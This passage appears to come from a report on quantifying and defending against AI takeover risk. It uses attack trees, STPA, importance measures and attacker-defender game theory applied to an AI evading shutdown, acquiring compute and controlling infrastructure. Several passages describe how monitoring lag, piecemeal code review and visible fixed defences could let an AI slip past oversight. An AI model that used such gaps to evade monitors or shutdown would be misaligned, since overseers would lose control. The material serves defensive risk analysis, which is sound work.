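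The biggest problem is that past discoveries reflect the abilities of the people who were searching. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, which is a reasonable way to judge the danger from similar people. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The findings about algorithms in use came just over four months later. In December, the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warned that cryptography was developing faster than people were used to. An estimate based on how often human researchers had found such weaknesses would probably have been too low once AI models joined the search.

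Red teams, groups that attack a system to test it, can find branches that the tree is missing. Anthropic and OpenAI gave this as a reason for testing their models' cryptographic abilities, since finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. A red team that uses the most capable AI available may also find routes that people alone would miss. Failing to find a route is weaker evidence than finding one, especially about what a later, more capable attacker could do.

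A branch can also stay open after people know about it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new encryption standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. Britain still expects organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

For some systems, a computer can search for attacks the analyst missed. *Attack trees: a notion of missing attacks* (Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues, 2019) pairs the tree with a separate model of the system, which lists the system's possible states and the actions that move it from one to another. A missing attack is a path through this model that reaches the attacker's goal but doesn't match any plan in the tree.

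In one example, a burglar has to switch off an alarm and go through a door. An analyst whose own alarm can be switched off from outside might assume that the burglar does this first. But some alarms can be switched off only from inside, so the analyst's tree would miss burglars who go through the door and then disable the alarm. A program could find that path, although the search becomes very hard for large trees.

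This is the most rigorous of these remedies, but the program can find only paths that the system model allows. Engineers might build a good enough model of the access controls in one data centre, but nobody could build one of the whole world. An attacker that knew facts missing from the model could find a path the program had missed.

### Harm without a broken part

Adding more branches to the tree may not be enough if the danger comes from how the parts of a system interact. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that fault trees trace bad outcomes to the failure of individual parts and so miss dangers that arise when no part has failed. Fault trees also assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

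Carlucci and colleagues prefer methods that treat safety as a problem of control. One of these, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the losses people want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. The analyst maps who controls what, how they act on it, and what feedback they receive, then looks for actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances and how they might come about. For example, a correct order to stop an AI agent can be useless if it arrives too late.

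One analysis applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. Using published safety policies and regulations, it found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the system of control. The documents named someone who could approve a temporary deployment before an audit, but nobody with the authority to pause or restrict one. The analysis used only public material, so a real company might have such a person.

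Monitoring could lag 30 minutes behind the agent, so an agent that acted every ten seconds could take 180 actions before anyone saw the first. Reviewers also judged each code change separately, so many acceptable changes might together weaken the company's safeguards without anyone making an obvious mistake.

An analyst could add "safeguards weaken gradually" to the example tree as a route to evading shutdown, so systems methods are partly another way to find missing branches. Feedback is harder to include because a tree runs in one direction, from the steps to the root. If an AI's attempt to get hardware alarms its owners, and their response makes the AI change its plan, a conditional probability can represent one round of this but not a long contest. Jackson and colleagues note that analysts could add time steps and defenders' responses, or simulate the individual actors, but a more detailed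 model includes more numbers that are uncertain.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also stresses that an AI system can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. The study used STPA to develop prompts that help people look for causes of lost control. It concentrated on a simple arrangement with one controller and did not fully cover groups of AI agents or self-improving AIs.

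STPA doesn't produce a probability of takeover, so it can't replace an attack tree for someone who wants to know whether a precaution cuts the risk by a tenth or by half. Different analysts may also draw different control structures from the same documents. They have to think of the dangerous situations themselves, so STPA, like an attack tree, can miss strategies beyond human understanding. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues consider it an open question whether their framework would apply to a superintelligence.

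## Dividing a defence budget across the tree

Defenders can't afford to close every route. An attack tree helps them compare precautions, but the best choice also depends on what each precaution costs, how well it works and whether the attacker can see it.

### Which steps matter most

Engineers rank the parts of a system with importance measures, and Rausand, in *Component Importance*, defines six of them. One, which Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the rate at which the probability of the root changes as the probability of one part changes. If the parts are independent, it equals

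P(root given that the part succeeds) − P(root given that the part fails).

This is also the probability that the part decides the outcome. The illustrative numbers in the example tree give:

- Control infrastructure: 0.496 × 0.44 ≈ 0.22
- Evade shutdown: 0.496 × 0.28 ≈ 0.14
- Acquire compute: 0.44 × 0.28 ≈ 0.12

Lowering the AI's chance of controlling infrastructure by one percentage point therefore lowers the chance of takeover by 0.22 points, compared with 0.12 points for compute. Infrastructure has the largest effect because it is the stage the AI is least likely to complete. The AI is more likely to have completed the other two, so the outcome more often depends on infrastructure.

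Another measure is named after Fussell and Vesely, the engineers who developed MOCUS. It is the probability that at least one working plan included the step, given that a takeover has happened.

| Step | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | Fall in the chance of takeover if closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, 0.3 | 0.089 | 60% | 2.7 points |
| Compute, 0.2 | 0.078 | 40% | 1.6 points |
| Compute, 0.1 | 0.069 | 20% | 0.7 points |
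| Shutdown, 0.3 | 0.111 | 68% | 3.3 points |
| Shutdown, 0.2 | 0.097 | 45% | 1.9 points |
| Infrastructure, 0.2 | 0.196 | 71% | 3.9 points |
| Infrastructure, 0.1 | 0.175 | 36% | 1.7 points |

The weaker infrastructure route ranks second by Birnbaum's measure because each percentage point a defender takes off its probability substantially lowers the chance of takeover. It ranks only sixth by Fussell and Vesely's measure because its probability is just ten percent to begin with.

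Fussell–Vesely scores can also make closing a route look more effective than it is. The best compute route belongs to a working plan in 60% of takeovers, but closing it would prevent only 44% of takeovers, because in the other 16% another compute route would also have worked. The scores can't rank the three stages either, because every takeover includes all three and each stage therefore scores 100%.

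Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, calculating Birnbaum's measure, and then looking for better data on the parts that score highest. For the example tree, experts would spend most of their time on infrastructure.

Birnbaum's definition assumes independence, so the ranking can change completely if one cause affects several stages. In the fully dependent version of the example tree, any AI that can complete a hard step can also complete every easier one. Lowering the best compute route's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.25 therefore doesn't change the chance of takeover, because every AI strong enough to control infrastructure can still get compute. Lowering the best infrastructure route's chance of success by one percentage point lowers the chance of takeover by the same amount.

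### Importance is not value for money

None of these measures accounts for cost. Suppose closing a compute route costs 1 unit, a shutdown route 2 and an infrastructure route 3. With 3 units, a defender could close the best infrastructure route, leaving a 2.2% chance of takeover, or close all three compute routes, reducing the chance to zero. The compute stage would therefore be the best use of the budget, even though it has the lowest Birnbaum score.

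Defenders may also be unable to close a route completely. Rausand's "credible improvement potential" allows for this by measuring the gain from replacing a part with the best one engineers could realistically build, rather than a perfect one. Suppose defenders could lower the best infrastructure route's chance of success only from 0.2 to 0.15, but could lower the best shutdown route's from 0.3 to 0.1. The first improvement would cut the chance of takeover by 1.0 percentage point and the second by 2.2, even though infrastructure has the higher Birnbaum score.

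The best way to divide the budget also depends on how improvement is measured. Halving the probability of any of the three stages halves the chance of takeover, so if the same money would halve any one of them, the defender has no reason to prefer infrastructure.

### What the same money buys at each gate

Suppose every step is certain to succeed if the defender spends nothing on it, and spending x units on a step cuts its probability of success to e^(−x). The first unit reduces the probability to 37%, the second to 14% and the third to 5%. The defender has 6 units to spend.

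If the attacker has six alternative routes and picks the weakest, the defender's best choice is to spend 1 unit on each, which leaves

e^(−1) ≈ 37%.

If the defender left even one route undefended, the attacker would be certain to succeed. Even with all six routes defended, an attacker who could try them all would succeed 94% of the time.

If the attacker needs six stages, the probabilities multiply and the exponents add up:

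e^(−x₁) × e^(−x₂) × … × e^(−x₆) = e^(−6) ≈ 0.25%.

The result is the same however the defender splits the money. To make six alternative routes equally safe against an attacker who picks one, the defender would have to spend 6 units on each, or 36 in all.

The split makes no difference only under the formula assumed for spending. If spending x cut a stage's probability to 1/(1 + x), each further unit would reduce it by a smaller proportion. Spending 1 unit on each of the six stages would then cut the probability of takeover to 1.6%, while spending all 6 on one stage would cut it to 14%. If a precaution did nothing until the defender had spent all 6 units on it, and then blocked the stage completely, the defender should spend the whole budget on it. So spreading the money is better when there are cheap first steps, such as fixing known software flaws, and concentrating it is better when projects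 are useless until finished.

The example tree combines both kinds of gate. Suppose all seven steps start out certain to succeed, the original formula applies, and the AI takes the best route at each stage. Splitting the 6 units evenly across the three compute routes leaves the AI with an e^(−2), or 14%, chance of success. Splitting them evenly across the two routes to either shutdown or infrastructure leaves e^(−3), or 5%. A stage with more routes takes more of the budget to defend. Spending all 6 units on a precaution that worked against every route to a stage at once would leave 0.25%.

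### Where to spend two closures

Return to the tree's usual numbers, and suppose the defender can afford to close exactly two routes. Closing both infrastructure routes completes a blocking set, so the chance of takeover falls to zero. Closing the best infrastructure route and the best shutdown route leaves

0.496 × 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 1.0%.

Concentrating the defence budget is better than spreading it across stages if the tree is complete. Spreading it becomes better if the analyst has missed a route to each stage and each missed route has a 0.2 chance of working.

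| Routes the defender closes | Complete tree | A missing 0.2 route at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 14.0% |
| Both infrastructure routes | 0 | 6.6% |
| The best infrastructure and best shutdown routes | 1.0% | 6.0% |

The missing route keeps the AI's chance of controlling infrastructure at 0.2 or higher. Once the defender has closed the best infrastructure route, closing the other lowers that chance only from 0.28 to 0.2, a cut of 29%. Closing the best route for evading shutdown instead lowers the AI's chance of evading it from 0.552 to 0.36, a cut of 35%.

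Concentrating the closures is better than splitting them if each missing route has less than a 12.5% chance of working, and worse if the chance is higher. The choice makes fairly little difference in this example. A defender who thought the two columns equally likely would face an average chance of 3.3% after concentrating and 3.5% after splitting.

Partly effective closures also favour splitting the budget. If the tree is complete but each closure only halves a route's chance of success, concentrating the budget leaves a 3.2% risk and splitting it leaves 3.0%. Concentrating is better only if a closure removes more than about 62% of the route's original chance of success. Closing both infrastructure routes is therefore the best policy only when the tree is nearly complete and the closures are mostly effective.

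Searching for missing routes may reduce the risk of takeover more than closing a second route. Suppose the defender closes only the best infrastructure route and spends the rest of the budget on a search that halves the chance of every missing route, from 0.2 to 0.1. The chance of takeover then falls to 5.1%, lower than with either pair of closures. The halving is an assumption, and a search that found nothing would leave the chance of takeover at 9.2%.

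### Putting the defences in the tree

An ordinary attack tree cannot show defences or the attacker's responses to them. In *Attack–Defense Trees*, Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2012) added defence nodes, which can appear at any level. An attack can have a countermeasure beneath it, the countermeasure can have another attack beneath it, and so on.

In their example, a company wants to keep the data in its hosting centre confidential. It fits locks to the doors, but intruders can force a lock or get hold of a key, so the company hires a security guard. The guard carries keys to every room, which gives intruders someone to bribe, overpower or rob. The company then installs cameras that staff watch from elsewhere. Similarly, rules that demand stronger passwords stop intruders from guessing dictionary words, but they also lead people to write passwords down or reuse them.

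A precaution can open a new route to takeover as well as close an existing one. For example, an AI that monitors other AIs may need broad access to a company's systems, so an analyst who adds such a monitor to a takeover tree should also add the ways an attacker might use it.

Copae and colleagues assigned a cost to each defence. Their programs calculate a Pareto front, the list of defence choices for which no cheaper choice makes the attack at least as expensive. In one of their examples, the attacker can choose between an attack that costs 5, which the defender can stop for 4, and one that costs 10, which the defender can stop for 8.

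- If the defender spends nothing, the attacker pays 5.
- If the defender spends 4 on stopping the cheaper attack, the attacker pays 10.
- If the defender spends 12, neither attack is possible.

Spending 8 to block only the more expensive attack is a waste, because the attacker can still use the cheaper one for 5. If the attacker needed both attacks, the defender could stop them by blocking just one, for 4.

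The program works up from the bottom of the tree. At each node it combines the lists from the branches, then discards every choice that another choice beats. Some defences work only in combination, so an analyst who assessed them one at a time would reject them. In another example, two precautions costing 5 and 10 do nothing separately but together raise the attacker's cost from 10 to 15.

Copae and colleagues also analysed a thief who can steal money from an account through either a cash machine or online banking. With no defences, the cheapest attack costs 90. Covering the machine's keypad costs the defender 30 and raises the thief's cost to 150, because online banking becomes the cheaper target. Adding confirmation by text message brings the defender's total spending to 50 and the thief's cost to 165. None of the options on the front includes a strong password, so buying one would waste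 money.

In those figures, the thief must trick the victim twice, once for the username and once for the password. If one successful trick provides both, the cheapest attack costs 80 and goes through online banking. The defender should then buy the text messages first, for 20, which raises the thief's cost to 90. Buying both defences for 50 raises it to 140. So a step that serves two goals can change which defence to buy first, as well as the overall risk.

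Shared steps also make the calculation much slower. On trees with 300 to 325 nodes, the method for shared steps took roughly 1,000 seconds, while the method for trees without them took about a thousandth of a second.

For a takeover tree, finding good inputs is a bigger problem than computing time. The bank example uses exact costs, while a takeover analyst might not know a cost to within a factor of ten. The method can use the probability of the attacker's best plan instead of its cost, but Copae and colleagues left the study of unreliable defences to future work.

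### When the attacker also chooses

Economists and engineers have studied the same choice as a game between an attacker and a defender. Their terms can be confusing because they describe the system under attack rather than the attack. A series system works only if every component works, so the attacker needs to break just one, which corresponds to an OR node in the attack tree. A parallel system works if any component does, so the attacker has to break them all, which corresponds to an AND node.

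In *Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values*, Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani (2005) combined reliability analysis with game theory. They found that the best defence depends on the system's structure, the cost-effectiveness of protection and the adversary's goals. In a series system, the defender should make every component an equally attractive target, so that the attacker gains nothing by switching targets. Spending 1 unit on each of six alternative routes follows the same rule.

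In *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, Hausken (2007) models a defender and an attacker who each choose how much to spend. In the simplest version, if the defender spends t on a component and the attacker spends T, the component survives with probability t / (t + T).

Suppose there are two components, both sides pay the same prices, and each values winning at 1. In the series system, each side spends 1/8 on each component, or 1/4 in total. Each component survives half the time, so the whole system survives a quarter of the time and the defender breaks even. The attacker wins three quarters of the time and gains 1/2 after costs. In the parallel system, the defender gains 1/2 and the attacker breaks even.

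Hausken calls the attacker's advantage in a series system a substitution effect, because an attacker who finds one component expensive to attack can switch to another. The attacker can keep this advantage even when the same effort costs it twice as much as it costs the defender. In that case, the attacker gains 0.26 and the defender 0.15.

These solutions don't always hold. Kovenock and Roberson's comment on Hausken's paper, also titled *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, shows that over much of the range such models cover, there is no pair of fixed plans that both sides would want to keep. For example, with three components in series and equal prices, a defender following Hausken's formulas would spend 3/16 of the system's value for a 1/8 chance that it survives. The defender would do better to give up, but then the attacker would need to spend almost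 nothing, and the defender could resume defending at little cost.

The solution is for both sides to act unpredictably. In *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2017) studied a harsher contest in which whoever commits more force to a target always wins it, and neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. A group of n targets adds n to their measure of the defender's exposure if the attacker needs only one of them, and 1/n if the attacker needs them all.

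Six alternative routes therefore give an exposure of 6, and six required stages give 1/6. If both sides value winning equally, a defender with six alternative routes leaves all of them undefended five times out of six, because defending them isn't worth the cost. With six required stages, the attacker doesn't attack five times out of six, but would always attack if it valued winning at least six times as much as the defender does.

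The theorem also covers trees with an AND at the top if the two sides swap roles. In its solution for the example tree's three, two and two routes, with equal stakes, the defender chooses one stage at random and contests every route to it. The defender picks compute a quarter of the time, and shutdown and infrastructure three eighths of the time each. This supports concentrating the budget on one stage, provided the AI can't predict which one.

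The attacker also concentrates its effort. In a related model, Kovenock and Roberson (2015) found that an attacker trying to disconnect a network attacks a single, randomly chosen set of nodes that is just sufficient to disconnect it, the counterpart of a minimal cut set. Effort costs money in these models, so the attacker doesn't pay for steps it doesn't need. An AI that could make extra attempts at almost no expense would have less reason to limit itself to one plan.

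Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2017), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, tested the theory in an experiment. When the greater force always won, attackers usually struck one random target, as predicted. When luck played a larger part, the predicted strategy was to attack every target, but many attackers still chose just one. According to Kovenock and Roberson's summary of an earlier version, attackers chose a single target almost 45% of the time and attacked every target less than 30% of the time. Human attackers can therefore be easier to stop than the theory predicts, but this is weak evidence that an AI would make the same mistake.

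### When the attacker sees the defences first

In most of these models, the defender moves first and the attacker responds, according to *Reviewing Game Theory and Risk and Reliability in Infrastructures and Networks* (Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang, 2025). Models with simultaneous moves are more common for fast-moving settings such as cybersecurity. Copae and colleagues also let the attacker see the defences, so their program for shared steps has to fix every defence before evaluating any attack.

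Whether the attacker can see the defences matters most when the attacker has alternative routes. Suppose there are six routes, any open one is certain to work, the attacker gets one try, and the defender can close only three. An attacker who sees the defences always succeeds. If the defender chooses the three routes at random and keeps the choice secret, the attacker succeeds half the time. If the attacker instead has to complete six stages, fully closing any one of them stops the attack, whether or not the attacker knows it is closed. Letting the attacker see the closed stage may even help by deterring an attempt.

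Visible defences can also give away information. Kovenock and Roberson describe a model by Powell in which only the defender knows which targets are weakest. The defender wants to protect those targets most, but extra protection would show the attacker which ones they are.

A defender who moves first may be able to change the tree's structure as well as the spending. In a model by Goyal and Vigier, which Kovenock and Roberson also summarise, a designer lays out a network and then defends it against attacks that spread from node to node. Under some conditions the best design is a star, with every link passing through one centre and all the defence placed there. A takeover defender might likewise make all large purchases of computing power go through one checkpoint, which would replace several routes with one. But overlooking a route around the checkpoint would be especially damaging, because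 the defender would have little protection anywhere else.

An AI trying to take over would probably know a lot about the defences. It might have read published safety plans during training, and an AI that writes its developer's software might be able to inspect the monitoring code. Defenders are safer assuming that the AI can see any fixed defence, such as a locked-down data centre or a list of forbidden actions. They have a better chance of hiding random choices, such as which servers an auditor will inspect tomorrow, if they make those choices late and on a system the AI can't read.
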